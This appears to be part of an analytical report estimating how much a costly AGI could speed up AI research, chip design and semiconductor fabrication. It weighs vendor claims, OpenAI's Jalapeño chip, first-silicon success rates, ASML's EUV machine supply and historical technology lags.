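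The gains so far from ordinary AI raise the baseline for measuring what a high-cost AGI would add. If ordinary AI already makes research 1.6 times as fast, an AGI that raises this to 2 times has sped it up by a further factor of only 1.25.

### Why a 52-fold gain can accompany a twofold one

The figure of 52 is a ratio of running times, so it can't be used directly in Amdahl's law as the speedup of a researcher's work. Even if AI did all coding and optimisation 52 times as fast as a person, a whole project would speed up only modestly.

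A ten-week project might consist of three weeks of coding and optimisation, three weeks waiting for training runs, two weeks choosing ideas and interpreting results, and two weeks of review.

| What AI changes | Total (weeks) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1 |
| Coding 3 times as fast | 8 | 1.25 |
| Coding 52 times as fast | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| Coding 52 times as fast, but review takes a week longer | 8.1 | 1.2 |
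| Everything except the training runs 3 times as fast | 5.3 | 1.9 |

Speeding up coding 52-fold instead of 3-fold saves less than another week. A modest speedup in all the thinking and checking saves more time than a huge one in coding, so a doubling of the overall pace suggests that AI is helping with much of the research cycle. OpenAI's data fit this, since its agents now monitor runs and answer technical questions as well as write code. One team that used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments has stopped because so few people came.

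The row with the longer review is realistic. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing so much more code. Its staff also now have far more ideas and prototypes than the company can pursue. An AI that makes proposals easier to produce can therefore make choosing between them more work, and choosing is the part of research that current systems do worst.

### How to judge a laboratory's claim

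Most of the errors in reading such claims can be caught with a few checks:

1. Identify the quantity. Lines of code, the share of work that AI leads and the success rate on tasks are not speed-ups.
2. Find the comparison. Anthropic's staff compared their output with having no AI at all, while METR compared Anthropic's progress with a period in which its researchers already used AI. A buyer on a fixed budget needs a third comparison, with the same money spent on people or experiments.
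3. Ask who chose and scored the tasks. A company that uses its own model as the judge should show that people agree with the judgements. A result on tasks with automatic scores should count for less if the real work has none.
4. Discount surveys heavily. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the way the survey framed them. Questions about what staff would trade away are probably more reliable than questions about how productive they feel.
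5. Add the full cost, including failed attempts, the chips that agents take from experiments, and the hours people spend on checking.
6. Estimate what share of the calendar the task takes up, apply Amdahl's law, and compare the answer with how fast the company's models have improved. If staff say they are 12 times as productive and the models improve twice as fast, the difference needs an explanation.

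A controlled experiment comparing the same researchers with and without AI would be better than any of these checks. METR says one would be hard to organise but extremely informative, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*.

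## Designing a chip

A laboratory can use a better algorithm as soon as tests succeed, but it can't use a better chip design until a factory makes the chip. An AGI without a body could do most of the design work, because engineers write, test and lay out chips on computers. The first test of a physical chip comes months after they finish the design, and it usually reveals something to correct.

### From specification to first silicon

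Engineers start from a specification of what the chip must do, how fast, and on how much power. They turn it into *RTL (register-transfer level) code*, which describes what the circuits do on each tick of the chip's clock. In *verification*, they simulate the circuits running test programs and look for behavior that doesn't match the specification. Software then converts the code into logic gates, places the gates on the silicon and routes the wires between them. If a signal arrives too late or the chip draws too much power, the engineers may have to change the code and repeat the later steps.

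*Tape-out* is when the company sends the finished layout to the factory. The first chips to come back are called *first silicon*. Engineers switch them on, run software on them and look for faults that the simulations missed. If they can't work around a fault in software, they correct the design and send it through the factory again, which is called a *respin*.

A leading chip takes 18 to 36 months to bring to market and costs well over $400 million, even with hundreds of engineers, according to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese overview of AI in chip design, gives 18 to 24 months for the design cycle. On a complex chip that takes about two years, writing and verifying the RTL code can take 12 to 14 months.

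Verification takes the largest share of the effort. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 engineers by the design-software company and Wilson Research Group, found that verification takes roughly half of project time. Siemens' *Part 8*, which covers the 2022 edition, reports that design engineers spent 49% of their time on verification and that the average project had about one verification engineer for each design engineer. If the verification engineers did nothing else, verification took about three-quarters of the two groups' combined time. SemiWiki reports, from the same series of surveys, that debugging takes 47% of verification time.

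If an AI did the 12 to 14 months of coding and verification instantly, a 24-month chip design would still take 10 to 12 months, a speed-up of 2 to 2.4 times, excluding manufacturing time.

### Fast checks and slow ones

| Step | What tests the work | How long the answer takes |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Judgement and rough models | Perhaps years, if the market changes |
| RTL code | Simulation, mathematical proof | Short for a small block, much longer for a whole chip |
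| Physical layout | Timing, power and area tools | Hours to weeks for each run |
| Circuit blocks from suppliers | The supplier's delivery, then joint tests | Depends on the supplier |
| First silicon | The chip itself | Months |

RTL code suits AI agents because a simulator gives a clear pass or fail. Layout is harder. Rob Knoth of Cadence, another design-software company, said in Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) that some tools take "days to weeks" to run. Intermediate results can also mislead, since a circuit that looks better as logic gates may look no better after the software has placed and wired them.

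An AGI couldn't make an existing layout tool finish sooner just by thinking, but it could start many runs at once, choose them better, or write a faster tool. A faster tool might help more than any single design decision. Dealing with suppliers is a separate problem. Shrikar Nag, whose start-up Tymeline sells agents that coordinate chip projects, argues in a WFTV article that even well-run projects rely on information one or two weeks old. That sounds plausible, but nobody has measured how much time his agents save.

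### The AlphaChip dispute

The best-known dispute over AI in chip design is about part of the layout step. In 2021 Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie reported in *Nature* that a program trained by trial and error could arrange a chip's large blocks in under six hours. They said its arrangements matched or beat human experts' arrangements, and Google used the method on its own AI chips.

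Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method as closely as they could and found that human experts, an older optimisation technique and a commercial tool mostly did better. The chip-design researcher Igor Markov published a separate critique of Google's evidence. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the San Diego team had not first trained the program on earlier chips, had used far less computing power and had stopped training too soon. But Google had done that earlier training on private designs that outsiders didn't have, so the two sides never ran the same test.

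*Nature* let the paper stand and added an addendum. Google named the method AlphaChip, released a trained version and said it had used AlphaChip on several generations of chips. The AlphaChip team's start-up, Ricursive Intelligence, raised $300 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $4 billion, according to Huxiu. The investment suggests confidence in the team, but it is not a replication of the paper's results.

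The dispute doesn't matter much for a forecast. If arranging the blocks takes two months of a 24-month design, cutting that to six hours makes the whole design only 1.09 times as fast.

### What the design-software companies claim

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate the market for chip design software, and all three now sell AI agents that operate their tools. Tom's Hardware collected their speed claims and found that every figure came from the vendors or their customers. They include:

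| Company | Claimed gain | What it covers | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synopsys | Up to 50 times | Time to validated RTL, against its own flow without agents | Synopsys |
| Cadence | Over 40 times (five weeks to under a day) | One round of RTL validation | Not stated; Nvidia used the agents |
| Siemens | More than 10 times | Characterising libraries of standard circuits | Siemens |
| Empyrean | 4 times (four weeks to one) | One layout task | Its chairman |
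| Synopsys | 2 times, up to 5 in select cases | Specification to verified RTL, against four to six months of team effort | Synopsys |
| Synopsys | 25–40% | Time to debug, in early evaluations | Synopsys, with AMD evaluating |
| Fujitsu | 10–30% | Productivity in writing RTL code | Fujitsu, in a Synopsys announcement |

The largest gains are on narrow tasks, as in algorithm research. Synopsys claims a 50-fold gain for validation but a two- to fivefold gain for the whole path from specification to verified code. Part of that gap may be real progress, because the larger claim came four months later.

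Even the broader claim implies a smaller speed-up when applied to a full design schedule. If a job takes five months of a 24-month design, doing it twice as fast saves two and a half months and speeds up the whole design by a factor of 1.12. Doing it five times as fast gives a factor of 1.2. The debugging claim implies a smaller gain. If verification takes half the project and debugging takes 47% of verification, cutting debugging time by 25–40% speeds up the design by a factor of about 1.06 to 1.1.

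Customers tend to report smaller speedups than vendors claim. Siemens advertises seven times the throughput for an AI tool that characterises circuit libraries, while the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, a customer Siemens quotes, reports that its internal processes became 20–30% faster. Both figures could be true if the tool does only part of the work in those processes.

The agents also depend on engineers. Cadence said in June 2026 that its agent had reached Level 5, the top of its autonomy scale, but Knoth narrowed this to "bounded Level 5 in one domain". Synopsys told Tom's Hardware that people would keep control of the crucial approvals.

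In Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of survey participants reported using AI beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly across verification. The survey's definition of AI includes older machine-learning methods. Participants mostly blamed the limited adoption on the difficulty of connecting AI to existing tools, poor data and lack of trust, rather than cost. Huxiu describes a typical pilot at a chip company, in which a team of fewer than ten people tries an agent for a year to 18 months before the company decides whether to use it more widely. A new AGI might face the same delay, which would make forecasts that ignore it too optimistic about the first generation of chips.

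### Processors designed by agents

In March 2026 Verkor, the start-up where Krishna and colleagues work, reported that its agent, Design Conductor, had carried out a whole chip design, from a 219-word specification to a finished layout, in 12 hours without human help. The design was a simple processor core for RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions.

The agent wrote the code, built its own tests, traced errors through the simulation records and revised the design when the layout showed signals arriving late. The core reached 1.48 GHz in the layout tools, short of the 1.6 GHz target, and its benchmark score was close to that of a 2011 Intel Celeron laptop chip.

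This is an impressive demonstration that an agent can connect the steps, but it is weak evidence of how long an advanced chip would take. Verkor used an academic model of a 7-nanometre process that no factory runs, so nobody could manufacture the core as designed. The core covers about 0.003 square millimetres without its memory caches, and the largest chip a factory can print in one piece is about 300,000 times that size. The agent also had a trusted simulator that gave the right answer for every instruction. A team inventing a new kind of chip would have to build such a simulator first.

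In May, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) acknowledged several limits of the first version, including weak reasoning about architecture and timing, and a need for very precise specifications. It also mentioned that some in the industry suspected the underlying AI models had been trained on open RISC-V designs. The new version spent 80 hours on a harder design, an accelerator for a recent method of compressing a language model's working memory. This partly addresses the suspicion, although Verkor again assessed its own product.

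*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes a more modest project that better shows how the work divides. A person set goals, suggested directions and approved the results while agents did the detailed work. They tested designs on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure instead of manufacturing a new one. The record lists 115 simulations, 40 attempts to fit a design onto the FPGA and only four runs on the physical board. Agents can run quick tests freely and save the slow ones for designs that pass. However, testing on an FPGA can't reveal every fault of a custom chip.

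Architect Labs, another start-up, claims that AI designed almost all of its chip. To judge that claim, a buyer would want to know how much of the design came from existing blocks, which decisions people made, and whether the manufactured chips worked.

### Jalapeño

The most important case so far is Jalapeño, a large chip for running language models that OpenAI developed with the chip company Broadcom. OpenAI (2026) announced that the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, with help from OpenAI's own models, and said this was probably the fastest any advanced high-performance chip had done so. The usual time from concept to tape-out is two to three years, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat*.

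Those two figures may not start from the same point. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) dates the start of design work to mid-2024 and counts about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out in November 2025. Compared with two to three years, nine months is a speed-up of 2.7 to 4 times, but 16 months is a speed-up of only 1.5 to 2.3 times. The 16-month figure is probably the fairer comparison with a timeline that starts at the concept.

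OpenAI credits Broadcom's expertise and close work between its hardware and software teams, as well as AI. Shan and colleagues, who visited OpenAI's laboratory, believe AI did speed up the design, but they add that the company also spent heavily, made pragmatic choices and had a very strong team. Nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison.

The evidence is clearer on what AI did than on how much time it saved. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the company's models explored possible implementations, shortened the cycle of design and verification, and improved the arithmetic circuits. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI had cut the area of two important kinds of block by 8% and 10%.

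The chip was also far from finished at tape-out. By late August 2026, nine months after tape-out, OpenAI had been testing actual chips for only about three months, which implies that manufacturing and packaging took roughly six. It was still qualifying the chip for production, and an improved version was being manufactured. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the output towards the end of 2027. Counting from mid-2024, the first limited use would take about two and a half years and large numbers well over three, so nine months is a small part of either period.

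### Why most first chips need another round

In the 2026 Siemens and Wilson survey, 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported *first-silicon success*, meaning the first version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* gives higher figures for earlier years, 24% for 2022 and 32% for 2020. However, Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) explains that the survey's recruitment method changed in 2024, so the fall from 14.4% to 5% is sounder evidence than the decline since 2020.

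In *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist who leads the study, warns against any single explanation. He points out that chips now have more processors, more software and stricter safety and security requirements. Many of the 2026 participants also work on processors and AI accelerators, which are hard to get right. The survey can't separate these influences, so it doesn't show that AI is to blame or that AI verification doesn't work. Siemens also sells verification tools, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

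Lee Harrison of Siemens told ETN that AI can add errors of its own and that Siemens had already seen this happen in projects (*Tekoäly tuli piirisuunnitteluun kuin tilauksesta*, a Finnish report on the company's tools).

Whether an AGI could avoid a respin depends on why the first chip failed. A colleague with enough time might have caught an ordinary logic error. The 2024 survey found fewer respins on projects that used formal verification (mathematical proof that a circuit behaves as intended) and other advanced methods, and an AGI could write far more proofs than today's engineers have time for. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that logic errors were still the leading cause of respins that year but had stopped growing, while problems with manufacturing yield, reliability, safety and security were increasing.

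Other faults come from how the parts interact. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes chips in which every block is correct, every proof passes and the software starts up in simulation, but the product still fails under real conditions. A single AGI that understood the hardware, the software and the power supply might anticipate more of these failures than separate teams do, but it couldn't rule out the ones that depend on how the factory's transistors actually behave.

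Even when a chip's first version works, a company may choose to make a second if it can improve the chip enough. Jalapeño's first version ran well enough for OpenAI to publish its results, and the second should do about 25% more work per watt.

### What a six-month design would save

Suppose an AGI cuts a chip's design time from 18 months to six. With Jalapeño as a rough guide, manufacturing and packaging would then take six months, testing and correction three, and manufacturing the corrected version another six.

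| Case | Design | First chips | Testing and correction | Corrected chips | Total months | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AGI | 18 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 33 | 1 |
| Design in 6 months | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 21 | 1.6 |
| Testing and correction also 3 times as fast | 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 19 | 1.7 |
| Design in 6 months, no second round | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 15 | 2.2 |
| Instant design | 0 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 15 | 2.2 |
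| Design in 18 months, no second round | 18 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 27 | 1.2 |

Designing the chip three times as fast makes the whole project only 1.6 times as fast. Once the design takes six months, getting the chip right the first time saves as much time as eliminating the remaining design work. If the chip needs two correction rounds instead of one, the project takes 42 months at the original design speed and 30 months at the faster one, so the speed-up falls to 1.4.

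If the probability of first-silicon success is 5% without the AGI and 50% with it, the expected times are 32.7 and 18 months, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The 50% is an assumption, and an optimistic one given the survey's evidence.

These totals are for a single chip. A company can start the next design while the factory makes the current one, and OpenAI says Jalapeño's successor is already deep in development and a third generation is taking shape. If each design took six months instead of 18, new chips could therefore come out three times as often, even though each would take just as long to manufacture. But engineers would have to start each design before learning much from the last chip, and each tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars.

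### What a better design can give on the same process

A faster schedule helps only if the new chip is much better than the old one. At the highest throughput, OpenAI measured 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt from Jalapeño as from Nvidia's Blackwell systems. But Blackwell uses an older manufacturing process and older memory, so part of that gain comes from newer manufacturing and memory rather than better chip design.

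Shan and colleagues prefer a comparison with Rubin, Nvidia's newer chip, which uses the same process as Jalapeño and the same generation of memory. The improved Jalapeño can do 13.4 quadrillion low-precision operations a second on 700 watts, and a Rubin compute die can do 17.5 quadrillion on 900 to 1,150 watts. Jalapeño's peak speed per watt is therefore between 2% worse and 26% better than Rubin's. Peak speed understates Jalapeño's advantage, because the chip is designed to keep its circuits busy rather than to raise the peak. Jalapeño beat Rubin's published results for text generated per megawatt, although all the figures came from OpenAI and Shan and colleagues watched only some of the tests.

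A reasonable guess is that a good new design on an unchanged manufacturing process gives 1.2 to 2 times as much useful work per watt. The high end applies where today's chips waste much of their capacity. A chip built around the calculations of one model might gain more, but it could be obsolete before it arrived, because companies have to predict their computing needs years ahead and AI sometimes changes before the chip is ready.

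Improving work per watt by 1.5 to 1.9 times would not make an expensive AGI cheap. Even if work per dollar rose as much, the AGI's price would fall only from $2,500 an hour to between $1,300 and $1,700. Reaching $25 an hour would take eight to twelve such improvements in a row, and designers would run out of waste to remove long before then.

Better software for existing chips can produce gains of similar size without waiting for a factory. OpenAI reports that, for selected parts of one model, routines written by its AI ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast on Jalapeño as those written by human experts. A laboratory with limited AGI hours should probably spend some of them on such software first.

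### Whether an expensive AGI would pay for itself

Using a high-cost AGI as an ordinary engineer would cost far more than hiring a person. A team of 300 people works about 900,000 hours in 18 months, which costs $135 million at $150 an hour. The same hours from an AGI would cost $2.25 billion at $2,500 an hour and $225 billion at $250,000 an hour.

The case for using AGI to design chips improves because one design is used for so many chips. At the H100 rental price of $2.50 an hour, a million chips provide about $22 billion of computing a year. A design that makes them 1% more productive is worth $220 million a year, enough to buy 88,000 hours of AGI work at $2,500 an hour or 880 hours at $250,000. AlphaEvolve's small savings at Google were likewise valuable mainly because they applied at such a large scale.

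Delays also cost money. If the factory would otherwise keep making the previous chip, users go without the improvement until the new one is ready. For a million chips that are 25% better, a year's delay costs about $5.5 billion. So if the $2,500-an-hour AGI brought the chip forward by 12 months, even replacing the whole team with it could be worth the money. A company with a $1 billion budget still couldn't afford that and would have to choose which 400,000 hours of AGI work to buy.

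Suppose the company instead pays an AGI $250,000 an hour to review a design for 1,000 hours before tape-out, at a total cost of $250 million. Avoiding a respin would save six months, worth about $2.75 billion on the same assumptions, so the review would pay for itself if it raised the chance that the first silicon works by more than about nine percentage points. For a chip that sells 100,000 units, the review would have to raise that chance by about 91 points, which is close to impossible.

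A high-cost AGI would have to outperform cheaper AI. Huxiu reports that the chip company Analog Devices pays ChipAgents, a start-up that sells design agents, $5 million a year plus usage fees that it expects to reach about $20 million. Where a simulator can test the result, thousands of attempts by cheaper AI may find a better circuit than a few hours of work by an AGI. An AGI's advantage would be greatest in choosing the architecture and anticipating failures between blocks. It would first need access to chip companies' private designs and records of past mistakes, which they rarely share.

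## Making chips and improving the manufacturing process

A finished chip design goes to a *fab*, a factory that builds many chips at once on a thin disc of silicon called a *wafer*. A wafer spends months in the fab, and a new fab takes years to build and equip. New kinds of transistors and new ways of printing circuits have usually taken decades to go from first prototype to volume production. An AGI would affect each of these delays differently.

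| Delay | Length | What thinking could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wafer's path through the fab | Months | Queues, the number of trial wafers | Each physical step |
| Building and equipping a fab | 3–5 years | Planning, scheduling, calibration | Construction, making the machines |
| Bringing a new method into production | About 12–40 years from the first prototype | The wait before anyone develops it, the choice of experiments | Test wafers, building new machines |

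### Months in the fab

Machines build a chip in layers. For each layer, they coat the wafer, print a pattern on it with light, and add or remove material where the pattern allows. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say the whole process takes months and estimate that an advanced wafer needs about 20 exposures in the most expensive printing machines. The current model of these machines can expose up to 230 wafers an hour, so at full speed 20 exposures take about five minutes per wafer. The wafer spends the rest of the time in other steps or waiting for the next machine.

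Better scheduling could shorten the queues, but fab managers want wafers always waiting for a machine that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They can move an urgent wafer to the front of each queue, which delays the others.

These months matter most for research, because engineers learn whether a change to the process works by running wafers through it. Suppose that improving a process takes 12 rounds, each with three months in the fab and one month of analysis, for a total of 48 months. If an AGI did the analysis instantly, the work would still take 36 months, a speed-up of 1.3 times. If the AGI also chose its tests so well that it needed only six rounds, the work would take 18 months, a speed-up of 2.7 times. Engineers can shorten some rounds by running test wafers through only part of the process.

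### Years to build a fab

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that the wait for AI chips grows with the size of the order. In 2023 a customer could rent ten in seconds, but 1,000 took weeks to months and 100,000 took months to years. An order for 10 million would take three to five years because it would require new fabs. Beyond that, the suppliers of machines, materials and trained workers would have to grow too. Much of that work can happen in parallel, but some tools have to be built first because they are needed to build others.

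Their main evidence is the chip shortage of 2020–2023. In 2021 alone, carmakers built about 11 million fewer vehicles and lost an estimated $210 billion of revenue for lack of chips, yet chipmakers took at least three years to meet their demand. In late 2022, delivery times for some fab equipment were 24 to 30 months.

The shortage is weaker evidence than it looks, because the delay reflects caution as well as construction time. Carmakers had cancelled orders in 2020, and a chipmaker has little reason to build a new fab if it expects the shortage to end before the fab opens.

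An AGI could probably help most at the beginning and end of a fab project. A four-year project might take one year for planning, two for construction and deliveries, and one for installing and calibrating machines. If an AGI made planning instant and halved the time for installation and calibration, the project would take two and a half years, which is 1.6 times as fast. Construction and deliveries would still take two of those years.

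Companies can also add advanced capacity inside an existing building. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips, is converting some lines from its old 28-nanometre process to its 3-nanometre one, according to an analyst's note quoted in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (Lapedus, 2026). This avoids some construction, but the lines still need new machines.

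### The machines that limit advanced chips

*Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography* prints the finest patterns on a chip. It uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres in the previous generation of machines, and a shorter wavelength allows finer lines. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers it with extremely precise mirrors.

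The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). heise online's *Lithography systems* gives a price of €170–200 million for a standard machine. Each machine is about the size of a bus and contains hundreds of thousands of components. Shipping one takes 40 freight containers, 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

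ASML's planned output therefore limits how quickly the world can add advanced chip capacity. The table counts only the standard machines. The first two figures come from ASML's *Financial performance*, and the rest follow from the plans ASML (2026) announced in July. Tom's Hardware worked out the yearly totals for 2027 and 2028 in *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

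| Year | Standard EUV machines | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 42 | Sold |
| 2025 | 44 | Sold |
| 2026 | About 65 | Planned |
| 2027 | About 85 | Planned |
| 2028 | About 110 | Under study |

In October 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that even the planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and that some customers already wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030. TD Cowen analyst Krish Sankar, quoted by Lapedus, estimates that TSMC could get 38 machines in 2027 but needs about 45.

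ASML has record profits, so it has a strong incentive to grow faster than 30% a year. Its plan to grow only 30% suggests a physical limit somewhere among its 5,100 suppliers, although a company may also hold back to avoid having too much capacity when demand falls.

Thinking might get around this limit by making each machine faster. ASML's *Strategic report* puts output at 160 wafers an hour for the previous model and 230 for the current one. A new model due in early 2027 will process 260. ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in fabs, and Tom's Hardware notes that these can add capacity much sooner than new machines or buildings. A faster machine increases a fab's output only if the rest of the fab can keep up.

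The number of machines is a poor guide to exact wafer output. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated that one machine could handle about 60,000 advanced wafers a year, and that half of the roughly 150 machines in the world in 2022 could produce about 2 million. But 75 machines at 60,000 wafers each would make 4.5 million. The 2 million figure agrees with their separate estimate of the world's output of leading-edge chips, so the most likely explanation is that machines in real fabs work well below their rated speed, or that chipmakers used many of them for other products. It is safer to rely on growth in the number of machines than on the output of each one.

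### Decades from prototype to production

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list six major improvements to the transistor and how it is made:

| Improvement | First prototype | Volume production | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strained silicon | 1991–92 | 2003 | About 12 years |
| Immersion lithography | 1989 | 2007 | About 18 years |
| Tri-gate transistor | 1987 | 2011 | About 24 years |
| EUV lithography | Work from the early 1990s, ASML prototype in 2006 | 2020 | About 25 years |
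| Gate-all-around transistor | 1988 | 2022 | About 34 years |
| Hafnium oxide insulation | 1967 | 2007 | About 40 years |

The average lag is about 25 years. Sanders picked the first six improvements that came to mind, and he may have missed earlier prototypes, in which case the true lags are longer.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conclude from this record that anything likely to improve chipmaking in the next 20 years already exists as a prototype in some laboratory. They estimate a less than 1% chance that an unforeseen idea will emerge and reach volume production within ten years and make transistors more than ten times cheaper or more energy-efficient.

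The lags start at the first prototype, which often came long before anyone needed the technology, so they don't show how long the work has to take. Chipmakers had little use for hafnium oxide in 1967, for example, because silicon dioxide worked well until its layers became so thin that current leaked through them. The 40-year lag for hafnium oxide therefore includes a long period in which almost nobody was working on it.

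The tri-gate transistor shows how funding can speed up development. In 1996 the American defence research agency DARPA asked for technologies that would work at 25 nanometres. A group at Berkeley won funding, started work in 1997 and published results on a closely related transistor in 1998. The tri-gate went into production 13 years later, roughly half the lag in the table. The computer industry took about five years to get one improvement in magnetic disk heads from breakthrough to mass production, though Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that this only involved swapping some materials for others.

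A newer case, ASML's High-NA EUV machines, suggests that strong demand doesn't remove the delay. These machines use wider optics than the previous generation to print finer patterns. ASML was rich, had customers waiting and was building on a working technology, yet it took almost ten years to deliver the first machine that met its full specification, in 2025. Intel plans to use High-NA machines for its next process in 2028, and TSMC by 2030–2031, so volume production would start at least 12 years after work began. Some of TSMC's extra wait is presumably a business decision, since Intel can buy the same machines now.

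Active development seems to take 10 to 15 of the typical 25 years, with much of the rest lost to a lack of interest or money. An AGI could remove most of the idle years by finding neglected ideas and showing which are worth funding. How much it could shorten the active years depends on how much of that time is spent thinking, which nobody seems to have measured. If thinking takes half the time, 12 years of development could not shrink below six without running fewer tests.

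This is of limited help with transistors, because the size of the possible gain is also uncertain. At room temperature, an ordinary transistor needs at least 60 millivolts of extra voltage to raise its current tenfold. This limit comes from thermodynamics, so no change of material or shape gets around it, and it stops designers from lowering the voltage indefinitely to save energy. Some alternatives could get below the limit, including the tunnel transistor, which Sanders favours.

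For a replacement to arrive in time for a 2043 forecast, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply three probabilities:

- a 20% chance that somebody invents a better device that factories can mass-produce by about 2035
- a 5% chance that it is more than ten times better
- a 30% chance that the industry can scale it up within 5 to 15 years

The product of the three factors is 0.3%. If an AGI doubled all three, the product would rise to 2.4%. Demand and budgets mostly affect the first and third factors, so a reader who blames the historical lags on weak demand can still agree that a tenfold improvement in transistors is unlikely.

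Ordinary progress has slowed as well. Each of TSMC's older processes fit 74–88% more transistors into the same area than the one before. In 2023, TSMC forecast gains of only 30% for its next main process and just over 10% for the one after, due in 2025. Together, they would give 1.43 times the density in about five years. If an AGI had doubled the pace of new processes, with the same gains from each, density would have about doubled in that time. A laboratory would notice the difference, but it would be too small to cut the cost of an AGI from $2,500 an hour to $25.

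### AI in process development

In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Kanarik and colleagues at the equipment maker Lam Research described a contest between engineers and algorithms to tune a *plasma etch*, in which an electrically charged gas carves narrow holes into a wafer. Tuning means finding settings for gas flows, pressure, power and temperature that give a hole of the right shape, and every test costs money. The researchers built a virtual etching chamber so that each contestant faced the same problem, and compared how much each spent to reach the target.

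According to slides from Lam Research, an experienced engineer needed $105,000 to reach the target, and an algorithm working alone needed $739,000. The cheapest approach, in which the engineer started the search and then handed over to an algorithm, cost $52,000. Semiconductor Engineering's *Virtual Process Game To Benchmark Performance of Humans And Computers* quotes the explanation that engineers did better in the early stages, while algorithms were far cheaper close to the target. *When And Where To Implement AI/ML In Fabs*, also from Semiconductor Engineering, reports that the engineers tended to change one or two settings at a time, while the algorithms changed many at once.

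The algorithms did poorly early on because they had so little data. Clean measurements from a new stack of materials are scarce, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Balancing AI And Engineering Expertise In The Fab* explains that a model with few examples tends to memorise them instead of learning the pattern. An AGI would apply knowledge of physics and chemistry, as the engineers did, so it might handle the early stage too.

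The contest is good evidence about how to divide the work but poor evidence about how much faster a fab could improve, because it measured cost rather than time, covered one step of a very long process, and used simulated wafers. *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, the summary of a later talk on the study, says the simulation was "not precisely predictive" of a real chamber. The combined approach also saved only $53,000, enough to buy 21 hours of AGI work at $2,500 an hour or 13 minutes at $250,000 an hour.

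More recent evidence comes mainly from companies describing their own work. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, wrote in the company's 2025 annual report that a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can matter inside its machines, and that AI models help predict such effects on a wafer. ASML also uses AI to develop products faster, sequence its production steps better and diagnose faults in customers' machines. It invested €1.3 billion in the French AI company Mistral in 2025, partly to extend this work. Dassen gave no figures for the time saved.

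How much an AGI could help depends on what provides the feedback:

- *Mask computation* should benefit a lot. A mask carries the pattern that the light prints. The light blurs fine details, so software calculates a distorted pattern that comes out right once blurred. An AGI can improve this software without waiting for a fab, though engineers still need printed wafers to check it.
- *Process simulation* could replace some test wafers, but only as far as the simulation matches the real chamber. Making it match takes measurements.
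- *Inspection* decides how much engineers learn from each wafer. ASML has developed a machine that looks for defects with many electron beams at once and expects more chipmakers to adopt it. An AGI with more data from each wafer would need fewer rounds.
- *Yield*, the share of chips that work, depends on finding what causes the defects. This is partly detective work in existing records, which suits an AGI, but a fab has to run more wafers to confirm each fix.

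Automated experiments would help most where a machine can run a short test immediately, and less with faults that only appear months later in the finished chip.

### The forecasts and what happened

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had to forecast how many wafers transformative AGI would need and whether the industry could make them. They assumed that chips in 2038 would do 100 times the work of an H100 at the same power. Training would then take between 20,000 and 1 billion wafers, and running enough AGIs to do a tenth of the world's work would take between 300,000 and 30 million. They treated seven levels of need as equally likely:

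| Wafers needed | Wafers a year, over five years | Yearly growth for 15 years | Chance of making them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | Under 20,000 | None | 99% |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | None | 99% |
| 1 million | 200,000 | 17% | 90% |
| 10 million | 2 million | 36% | 50% |
| 100 million | 20 million | 58% | 10% |
| 1 billion | 200 million | 85% | 5% |
| Over 1 billion | Over 200 million | Over 85% | 2% |

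The average is 51%, or 46% with electricity included. The growth rates start from Nvidia's production in early 2023, estimated at 20,000 wafers a year.

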